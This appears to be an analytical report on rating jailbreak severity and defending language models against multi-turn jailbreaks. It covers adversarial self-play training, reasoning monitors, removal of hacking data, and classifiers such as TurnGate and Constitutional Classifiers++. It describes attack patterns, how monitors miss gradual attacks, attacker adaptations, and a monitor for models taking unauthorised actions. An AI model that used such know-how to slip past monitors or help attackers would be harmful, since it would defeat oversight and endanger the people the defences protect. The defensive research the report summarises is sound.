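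In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that uses similar criteria and adds a fourth, how easily an attacker could discover the technique. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it with Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). Its five levels run from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

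Reviewers score capability first. The score is lower if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could tell which ones work. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, reviewers rate it CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise, they add the scores for all four criteria to get a provisional level. They can't lower that level, but they may raise it, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if a single output is dangerous enough even when the technique is unreliable.

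Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents multiplying the risk by some factor, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. Capability needs its own rule because, in a sum, a harmless jailbreak that scores zero for capability could still get a high rating for being public and easy to use.

Two hypothetical findings show how an attack's severity differs from its success rate. In the first, users can always persuade a model to describe an old software flaw in insulting language, but every security scanner already detects that flaw. In the second, a public technique lets people with no special skill obtain expert-level attacks on many kinds of software, but it works only one time in ten.

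| | Insulting description of an old flaw | Expert-level attacks for novices |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | None | Very high |
| Scope | One known flaw | Many kinds of software |
| Ease of use | High | High, since a program can retry automatically |
| Ease of discovery (Anthropic's draft only) | Already public | Already public |
| Level on Anthropic's scale | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The attack success rates are 100% and 10%, so a tester who ranked the findings by success rate would send the wrong one to be fixed first.

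Developers and outside researchers often disagree about severity. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports from his organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute the severity of the findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least see which score they disagree about. They are likely to disagree most about the capability score, because it depends on what the reviewers compare the model with.

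### What if another model is easier to break?

Anthropic's draft compares a jailbroken model with the tools available at the time of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because scanners routinely find the flaw.

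The same reasoning applies when the existing tool is another AI model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* observes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model available. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain they tested. A public jailbreak for its predecessor worked unchanged. If that model could give an attacker the same help, a small weakness in a better-guarded model would add little danger, while a stricter filter would still make the better-guarded model less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic accepts this trade-off for Fable 5. It aims to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting defenders find the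 flaws those models can.

The argument depends on the other model being equally capable at the dangerous task, which a high ASR doesn't show. A model can still be both highly capable and easy to break, since capability scores account for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance in the results Davies presents.

The main objection is that every developer could use the same excuse. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and both are easy to jailbreak. Each company can truthfully say that an attacker could get the same help from the other, so both rate the added risk from their own weakness at zero and leave it unrepaired. The attacker still gets far more help than if both models resisted attacks. Each release can also add to the help already available to attackers, which makes the excuse easier to use for the next release.

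0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from an AI security group, rates a technique as more severe if it works on ten models than if it works on one, because the method gives weight to how widely the technique could do damage. Anthropic's draft measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options, so a weakness that many models share can rate low on Anthropic's scale and high on 0DIN's.

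Strengthening one model can also reduce the danger while a weaker one remains available. For example, an attacker might try four equally capable models in random order, without knowing which are weak. A weak model complies immediately, while a strong one refuses, giving its developer a 20% chance of catching and stopping the attacker before the next attempt. With two strong models and two weak ones, the attacker is stopped about 13% of the time. Strengthening one of the weak models raises this to about 26%. The benefit disappears if the attacker knows which model is weakest, which public rankings make more likely.

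FAR.AI's results further weaken the excuse, because every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. The developers of the models that were easier to attack could therefore have done more.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls how to choose a fair baseline an open question that may benefit from common practices across the industry. Developers could report two ratings for each jailbreak, one compared with current models and one compared with what people could do without any frontier model. The first would help them decide which repairs are most urgent. The second would keep a weakness from scoring zero merely because several companies' models share it.

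## How can the model itself be made to hold firm over a long conversation?

A developer that finds a dangerous weakness can change the model or strengthen the safeguards around it. Changing the model matters most for open-weight releases, because users can run them without the filters. Developers have four main ways to change the model: training it on whole conversations, training it against an automated attacker, training it to reason about its policy before it replies, and leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

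### Why training on single messages may not carry over

Refusal training on single messages gives a model little practice with harm that emerges gradually. Late in a multi-turn attack, most of the conversation consists of ordinary questions and the model's own helpful answers, and its training may have included no examples of refusing at such a point.

In earlier research that Young reviews, Alexander Wei and colleagues give two general reasons why jailbreaks work, and both apply to conversations. First, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training, so a model can follow a long, unusual conversation without having learned to refuse in one. Second, developers train models to be both helpful and safe, and these aims can conflict. A long, cooperative conversation probably makes the conflict worse, because another helpful answer is the most natural way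 to continue it.

Conley and Chang cite a study by Singhania and colleagues in which models were 71% more vulnerable after five-turn conversations than in single-turn tests. Training on single messages still has some value in a conversation. When Wei, Lee and Erichson replayed successful two-turn attacks, more than half worked when only the last message was sent, so a model that refused single messages more reliably might have stopped some of them.

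### Training on whole conversations

The most direct remedy is to include multi-turn conversations in safety training. The developer collects or generates conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges gradually, and rewards the model for recognising it and giving only safe help from then on. One published method, Multi-Turn Safety Alignment, repeatedly generates multi-turn attacks and trains the model against them.

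The developer has to decide which model writes the replies in each training conversation. Fixed transcripts may contain another model's replies, in which case the model in training learns to respond to a history it would never have produced. If the model writes its own replies during training, the examples match the conversations it will have in use, but the developer has to regenerate them as the model changes.

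A ten-turn conversation takes about 30 model calls if an attacker, a target and a judge each act once per turn. At 2.5 cents per call, the rate in Young's replication, 100,000 such conversations would cost about $75,000, ten times as much as 100,000 single exchanges. Using a frontier model would cost more, but a large developer could probably afford it.

The developer also has to decide which replies to score. Rewarding only a refusal at the end would also reward a model that had already given away most of the dangerous information. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes tests that score every reply in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with a simulated user who adapts to the model's answers. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. It also improved on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message revealed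 the user's intent. These gains reflect Astra's training as a whole, so they can't show how much any one method contributed.

The main risk of training a model on many conversations that turn harmful is over-refusal, because the model could learn to treat length or a change of subject as a warning sign. A nurse who asks about overdoses after an hour of routine questions might be refused, even though the same question would have been fine as an opening message. The developer can reduce this risk by also training the model on harmless conversations that take similar turns and rewarding it for continuing to help. The developer should also measure over-refusal late in conversations, because a test of single harmless prompts would miss the problem.

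### Training against an automated attacker

A fixed set of attacks has another weakness. According to *GPT-Red*, the attacks that developers gather from human red-teamers, other models and real incidents are too few, and a model can learn to resist those particular patterns while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI's answer was to train the attacker too. GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models train at the same time. Each round has five steps:

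1. The program chooses a task, a defender and the place where the attacker may insert text.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
4. The defender faces the final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing its original task.
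5. The training program adjusts both models so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find new ones. The variety of defenders also matters, because in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

OpenAI used a smaller model to compare self-play, in which the attacker also learns, with training against attackers that did not learn. On tests kept out of training, the self-play model improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

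Most of these attacks were prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI set harder tests for instructions hidden in other material. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and it kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. The model's success rate on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so some of its resistance carried over to new attacks and tasks, but far from all of it.

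Those tests used attacks and tasks held out from training, but the attacker was still GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 was also tested on a set of attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition, and the results showed that it resisted all of them after OpenAI corrected one grading error. However, the competitors wrote those attacks against older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

The same method can train models to resist jailbreaks in conversation. In GPT-Red's multi-turn tasks, the attacker can steer a harmless conversation for several turns before making a harmful request. A judge scores how close the defender's output comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it. But *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks generally, so the prompt injection results are only indirect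 evidence that adversarial training helps a model resist attacks over a long conversation. Astra provides more direct evidence, because it did better than earlier models against adaptive multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Training GPT-Red used roughly as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, in which developers reward the model for good answers. OpenAI can use GPT-Red to train several models, but it has to keep improving GPT-Red as those models become more resistant. It also has to guard GPT-Red closely, and it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

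The effect of the training on over-refusal depends on the rewards. In the prompt injection tasks, a defender that refuses everything fails to complete its original task and so loses reward. In the jailbreak tasks, refusing everything would also lower the harm score, so the developer needs to include harmless requests elsewhere in the training to discourage it. OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and found the model's normal abilities unaffected.

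### How much of Astra's 91.5% comes from the choice of prompts?

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, refused 59% of the time, so GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost five times as often. These figures appear to come from the fixed set of prompts described in the system card. OpenAI built that set by instructing attacker models, including GPT-Red, to jailbreak its past models.

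Choosing prompts in this way favours the newer model. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of all candidate prompts, and whether a prompt works on one is independent of whether it works on the other. A tester collects 1,000 prompts that worked on the older model and sends them to both. The older model refuses none and the newer one refuses about 900, so their refusal rates differ by about 90 percentage points even though the models are equally resistant.

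The effect is smaller in practice because related models share weaknesses, so a prompt that beats one often beats the next. Replies also vary from run to run, and an attack that worked once may fail later. This may be one reason why GPT-5.6 Sol refused as many as 59% of the prompts. But *GPT-Red* shows that the effect is real. When OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine models, the attacks that beat one did not always beat the other eight. Astra would therefore probably have had some of its advantage even if it were no harder to jailbreak. OpenAI expected the older models to do worse on this set, and warns that their scores don't represent ordinary use.

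Half of the prompts in the set came from a held-out attacker, but this doesn't remove the advantage from selection, because that attacker also targeted older models. A combined score can also hide a difference between the two halves. If Astra refused 99% of the familiar attacker's prompts and 84% of the held-out attacker's, it would average 91.5%, but the 84% would be a better guide to how it would handle a new attack.

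To compare the models more fairly, a tester would give the same attacker the same number of attempts against each and let it develop new attacks for both. A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking that old jailbreaks stay patched.

A stricter policy can also raise a refusal rate. At launch, OpenAI had Astra decline advanced security work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. A model that declines nearly all such work gives an attacker less to build on, but it is also less useful to defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts it had flagged as higher risk, so that other users would face fewer refusals. On sensitive topics overall, Astra handled harmful requests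 more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer legitimate ones. The lost usefulness to security researchers therefore resulted from OpenAI's policy on cyber work, and was not an unavoidable effect of making the model more robust.

### Does reasoning before the reply help?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers can train it to use this step to compare the request with a written safety policy, a method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI called deliberative alignment in 2024. This could be especially useful in a long conversation, because the model can review the earlier messages and work out what they mean together before it replies.

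Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast offers the best evidence that reasoning helps against multi-turn attacks. With reasoning on, the multi-turn attack success rate fell by 44.83 percentage points, a relative drop of 51%, compared with a relative drop of 30% for single-turn attacks. The larger multi-turn drop fits the idea that reasoning helps a model interpret the conversation history.

The difference is too large to be chance. Even if each of the roughly 97 conversations per setting counts as only one observation, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. But reasoning may not have caused all of it. Conley and Chang treat the two settings as one model and describe their study as "comparative rather than causal". They accessed Grok only through xAI's service, so they couldn't rule out other changes between the settings. Reasoning also did not make Grok safe, since its rate was still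 the third highest of the 15 that Cisco measured.

Young reports an even larger difference between two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking. Young says the two models have the same architecture, size and training data, and concludes that the thinking mode caused the difference.

The 55-point gap between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking is good evidence that Kimi K2 Thinking was harder to jailbreak with this attack, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking is a separate model, not a setting of Kimi K2, and Moonshot released it later with its own weights. Kimi K2 had not learned to reason at length before answering, so Moonshot had to train the new model to do it, and that training may also have changed how the model refuses. Cogito 2.1, which Young also classes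 as a reasoning model, failed on 96% of requests.

A later audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), has a similar problem. Kimi K3 with reasoning on ran on Moonshot's own service with its filter active, while Kimi K3 with reasoning off ran on another company's servers without that filter. Any difference in jailbreak resistance could come from the reasoning, the filter or the host.

Other studies have found that reasoning makes models less safe. According to Young's review, Wang and colleagues report that large reasoning models became consistently safer with thinking turned off. In another study, an attack on models' visible reasoning cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. Chen and colleagues did find a benefit from reasoning, but a much smaller one than either Grok or Kimi appears to show. Their attack success rate was 34.94% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 39.14% for its non-reasoning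 counterpart.

Young suggests that the type of attack explains the conflict. Reasoning may help a model to recognise a general attack, but it also gives an attacker something new to target. What the model has learned to reason about probably matters too. A model that has mainly learned to reason about mathematics and code may apply the same skill to fulfilling a harmful request, while one that has learned to reason about safety policy is more likely to notice the harm. With ARMOR, a method that trains models to reason about safety policy, attacks succeeded 6% of the time.

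A better experiment would run the same weights with reasoning on and off, keeping the host, filters, attackers and attempt budget the same. Some of the attackers should target the reasoning itself. Until someone does this for several frontier models, the evidence supports using reasoning as one layer of defence, but not assuming a benefit of 45 or 55 points. If customers can switch reasoning off, the developer also needs to test the model with it off, because an attacker can choose the weaker setting.

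Reasoning before each reply takes extra computation and time, even when the request is harmless. If a model writes 900 words of reasoning before a 300-word answer, it produces four times as much text as it would without reasoning. A developer can train a model against an automated attacker once, but the extra computation for reasoning continues for as long as people use the model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

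Removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to leave the model with less dangerous knowledge, whereas the other three remedies make it less likely to use that knowledge for an attacker. A jailbreak may still succeed, but the attacker gets worse help. The approach is especially useful for open-weight models, since users can easily remove trained refusals but have to teach the model anything it never learned.

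Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

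| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Its score fell below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's, so on this test Moonshot did not release the most capable open model for hacking. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the released model still scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws.

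One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot chose to keep. The removal may also have come too late to affect much of the model's knowledge. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later training. If so, any hacking knowledge in that base would have remained.

Outside tests were less favourable to Moonshot. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three simulated computer networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic has more capable models than Mythos 5, so Moonshot may still have met its aim of not extending the absolute frontier.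 But even after the removal, the release extended what people can do with a model they download and control.

The removal makes the model less useful to defenders as well as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, but the removal makes Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at related work. The effect on ordinary programming appears small. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, although this doesn't show what it would have scored without the removal.

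The protection may also be temporary, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on the missing material. Good general coding skills could make that easier. Before publishing the weights, a developer can try this retraining itself and measure how much data and computation it takes. If retraining that costs a few hundred dollars brings the score back to 90.5%, the removal offers little protection against a determined attacker.

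## What can safeguards outside the model add?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add checks around it. These may stop a harmful conversation when the model's training fails to, and they differ mainly in how much of the conversation they examine.

| Safeguard | What it reads | When it can act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter | The latest message | Before the model replies | Little computation, but it misses gradual attacks |
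| Conversation classifier | All the messages so far | Before or after each reply | More text to process at every turn |
| Exchange classifier | The reply, together with the conversation that led to it | While the model is writing, or just before delivery | A second model running beside the first |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | While the model is writing | Almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's internals |
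| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning and its actions | Before or during an action | Another model to run, and interruptions to legitimate work |
| Account monitor | Many conversations, sometimes from several accounts | Usually after the first harmful replies | Stored data and reviewers' time |

### Why a message filter misses a gradual attack

Suppose someone asks a chat model when a museum's guards change shift, then how a certain alarm works, then how long the police take to reach that part of town. A novelist or a student might ask any of these questions, and only the whole series suggests a burglary. A stricter filter on individual messages doesn't help much, because it also blocks people who ask the same questions innocently. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector has to read the dialogue history, since intent may be split across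 turns or hidden in material the model has retrieved.

A rule that flags conversations just for being long would be a poor substitute. In controlled experiments, Li and colleagues found that the success of multi-turn attacks depended more on how the attacker organised the harmful purpose across turns than on the amount of context or the number of queries.

A filter can miss an attack even when it sees the whole conversation. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave several monitors the conversation history and the model's next reply, and asked whether to block the reply. Meta's small classifier, Llama Guard, missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations. These conversations had been built to avoid openly harmful requests and answers, which are probably what Llama Guard detects.

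A classifier can learn the pattern from examples. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses 98,626 training conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks start harmless and gradually turn harmful, and others contain one hostile message late in an ordinary chat. Each conversation is labeled only as a jailbreak or safe. The label doesn't show when a jailbreak became dangerous, so the classifier may learn to distrust the harmless opening as well. When Shen and colleagues trained a small model this way, it missed only 8.9% of harmful conversations but blocked 39.1% of harmless ones.

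### Blocking the reply that completes the attack

Shen and colleagues built a monitor, TurnGate, that tries to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. They define that turn as

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

where $x_t$ is the conversation up to turn *t*, including the reply that the user has not yet received, and *g* is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could now achieve the goal. The reply matters because the same question is safe if the model answers in generalities and dangerous if it supplies the missing detail.

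A monitor's usefulness also depends on when it acts. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no training and also evaluates the model's replies, but only after the user has received them, and it uses the result only at the next turn. The warning therefore comes too late if a single partly helpful reply completes the attack, which the design assumes is rare.

Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to block harmful conversations at the right turn, penalising it for blocking too early or too late. The training data consisted of 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, produced by an adaptive attacker, and 8,000 harmless ones on similar subjects.

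| Monitor | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the conversation and the next reply | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Small model trained with one label per conversation | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 83.4% |

TurnGate has the best balance in the table between catching harmful conversations and allowing harmless ones. Much of its advantage probably comes from its turn-by-turn training, since reading the replies doesn't guarantee better detection. GPT-5.2 caught more harmful conversations when it could not read the replies, though it also blocked twice as many harmless ones.

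Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against an attacker that changed course whenever the monitor blocked a reply. The attacker succeeded 26% of the time with five attempts. With 25 attempts, it succeeded just under 68% of the time, compared with about 77% against the next-best defence. TurnGate would therefore be more useful alongside account controls that stop an attacker after a few blocks.

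Even these results may be optimistic, because the test used the same kind of attacker that had generated the training data. The benefit was smaller against a different attacker. It also depended on the subject of the training data. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%.

A model of TurnGate's size adds little computation, but it has to see the complete reply before the user does, so the user can't watch the reply appear as it's written. TurnGate also blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues had chosen these to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on everyday chats should be much lower, but chemists and security engineers may have many conversations like them.

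### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic generated training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier did not receive the user's question, so it could miss a disguised answer that looked harmless on its own.

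*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then checks the reply in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. This took 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for ways to run it less often. They tried a small classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. In the production version, an activation probe does the screening.

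A model computes a large set of internal numbers for every token (word fragment) it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word would not trigger a block. For a mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe needs so few because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed.

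In the production version, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

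| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (production) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

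The clearest result is that the production version uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier it was developed from. It also refused less, at 0.05% compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the original system. The improvement looks larger in their own comparison because they use the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original system in 2025.

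Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get the production version to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one high-risk jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. It took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got answers that detailed to all eight questions.

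These counts are too small to show how much more robust the production version is than the first one. The production version had one jailbreak in 198,000 queries, and the first had 13 in 695,000. If the two were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the production version would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The questions and bounties also changed between rounds.

Hours of human effort are also weak evidence of how well classifiers resist automated attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack described earlier, also got nearly every harmful request past Anthropic's later classifiers. The classifiers may still make such an attack easier to catch, since an automated search tends to trigger many blocks before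 it succeeds, and an account monitor can count them.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to disrupt automated attacks that use a judge's scores to revise each message. Their defence rewrites each of the target's replies so that it means the same but looks more harmful to a judge. The attacker then revises its messages based on misleading scores, or stops early because the judge has wrongly scored the attack as a success. A separate check rejects any rewrite that changes the reply's meaning.

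Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests and five multi-turn attacks. D-Judge reduced the attacks' average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%, while the best conventional filter in the comparison reduced it only to 40.4%. With D-Judge, Crescendo's success rate fell from 81.8% to 12.0%. X-Teaming, the most successful attack against D-Judge, fell from 73.0% to 17.0%.

The researchers then tested two ways for X-Teaming to adapt. Warning its judge that the replies might have been rewritten left the success rate at 17.0%. Letting the attack continue after an apparent success raised it to 30.8%, so part of D-Judge's effect comes from making attackers quit too soon. Both adaptations were simple, and neither involved training an attacker against the defence.

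The protection also weakens when the attacker uses a better judge. With a different scoring scale, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was. Attackers will probably adopt newer judges over time.

D-Judge never blocks anything. If the target gives dangerous help, the rewritten reply contains the same help. It therefore offers little protection against a person who reads the replies without a judge model or, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, against attacks prepared on another model.

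D-Judge can also mislead honest testers. Gong and colleagues had to score the original replies because the rewrites would have distorted their results. An outside tester with access only to the public product doesn't have the original replies, so a developer that adopts D-Judge would need to provide them.

The rewriting takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, or about 2.2 seconds for a 400-token reply, and an ordinary reply needs 1.5 rewrites on average to pass the check on meaning. The average score for ordinary answers fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10 on one general test, but hardly changed on a test of following instructions. The first test may exaggerate the loss, since it also relies on a judge model.

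### Reading the model's reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a monitor can read that text too. The reasoning may reveal a purpose that the user has kept out of their messages. Timm and colleagues recommend screening it along with inputs and outputs. The monitor can then act before the model answers or uses a tool, but it can't find the purpose in the reasoning if the model skips that step or doesn't mention the purpose there.

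OpenAI runs such a monitor on Astra, mainly to catch the model taking unauthorised actions. The monitor can stop a task automatically, and OpenAI warns that it will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who call the model from a program, the task stops without that option.

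*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the conversation after each reply. A short instruction added to the conversation prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The server still holds the processed conversation in memory, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few tokens of output.

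With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Comparing the two can't reveal harm that both missed. However, Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Because the assessment happens after the reply, it helps to catch a user's next attempt but can't withdraw the answer already given.

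### Joining evidence across conversations

OpenAI has given its monitoring of high-risk accounts more context to catch misuse split across separate chats. Linking conversations also lets a developer combine signals too weak to act on separately.

For example, suppose each of an ordinary user's conversations has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged. After 100 conversations, about 9.5% of ordinary users will have at least one flag, but only about 0.015% will have three or more. An attacker careful enough to be flagged in just one conversation in five has a 79% chance of three or more flags after 20 conversations. A rule that acts on the third flag would catch most of these attackers and very few ordinary users.

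This calculation assumes that false flags are independent. They aren't for a virologist, whose everyday work may trigger the same flag repeatedly, so the account monitor also needs information about who the user is and what the work is for. An attacker can also spread the conversations over several accounts, and the developer then has to find evidence that the accounts are linked.

Account monitoring usually requires the developer to store conversations, which some business customers forbid. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud. The system entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

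### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 10,900 flags. Only 900 of those flags, or 8%, will be correct.

A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations can remove most of the errors. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful conversations that reach it and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

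| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the monitor | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 810 | about 100 | 89% |

The second check can be expensive because it runs on so few conversations. If it costs 100 times as much per conversation as the monitor, it still adds only 11% to the total bill. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues could afford to run a separate classifier on the 5.5% of traffic that their probe escalated.

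The second check also raises the number of harmful conversations missed from 100 to 190. The 1% error rate may be too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the second check are those that looked most suspicious. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of them, only 45% of the final flags would be correct.

This problem does not show up in laboratory tests. On a test set in which half the conversations are jailbreaks, like the 98,626 training conversations described earlier, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be right. The false positive rate also has to be measured per conversation, because a monitor's errors add up over many replies, just as a judge's do. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each of ten replies, it will flag about 1% of harmless conversations, or 100,000 in this example. Self-assessment's 1% false positive rate would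 have the same result, so its priority scores are important because they let reviewers start with the most serious cases.

A developer can accept more false flags when the consequences of a flag are mild. Refusing 0.05% of 10 million requests means 5,000 refusals, and if only 1,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, at least 80% of those refusals would be mistakes. Each mistake denies a user one answer, which may be tolerable, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if every flag led to a closed account.

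### When a second layer helps

Developers combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this defence in depth. If either of two layers can block a reply, a harmful one gets through only when both fail:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses}) \times P(B\text{ misses} \mid A\text{ misses})$$

Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, together they miss 1%. If B misses half of the attacks that A misses, together they miss 5%. If a shared weakness means that every attack that gets past A also gets past B, together they miss 10%, the same as one layer alone.

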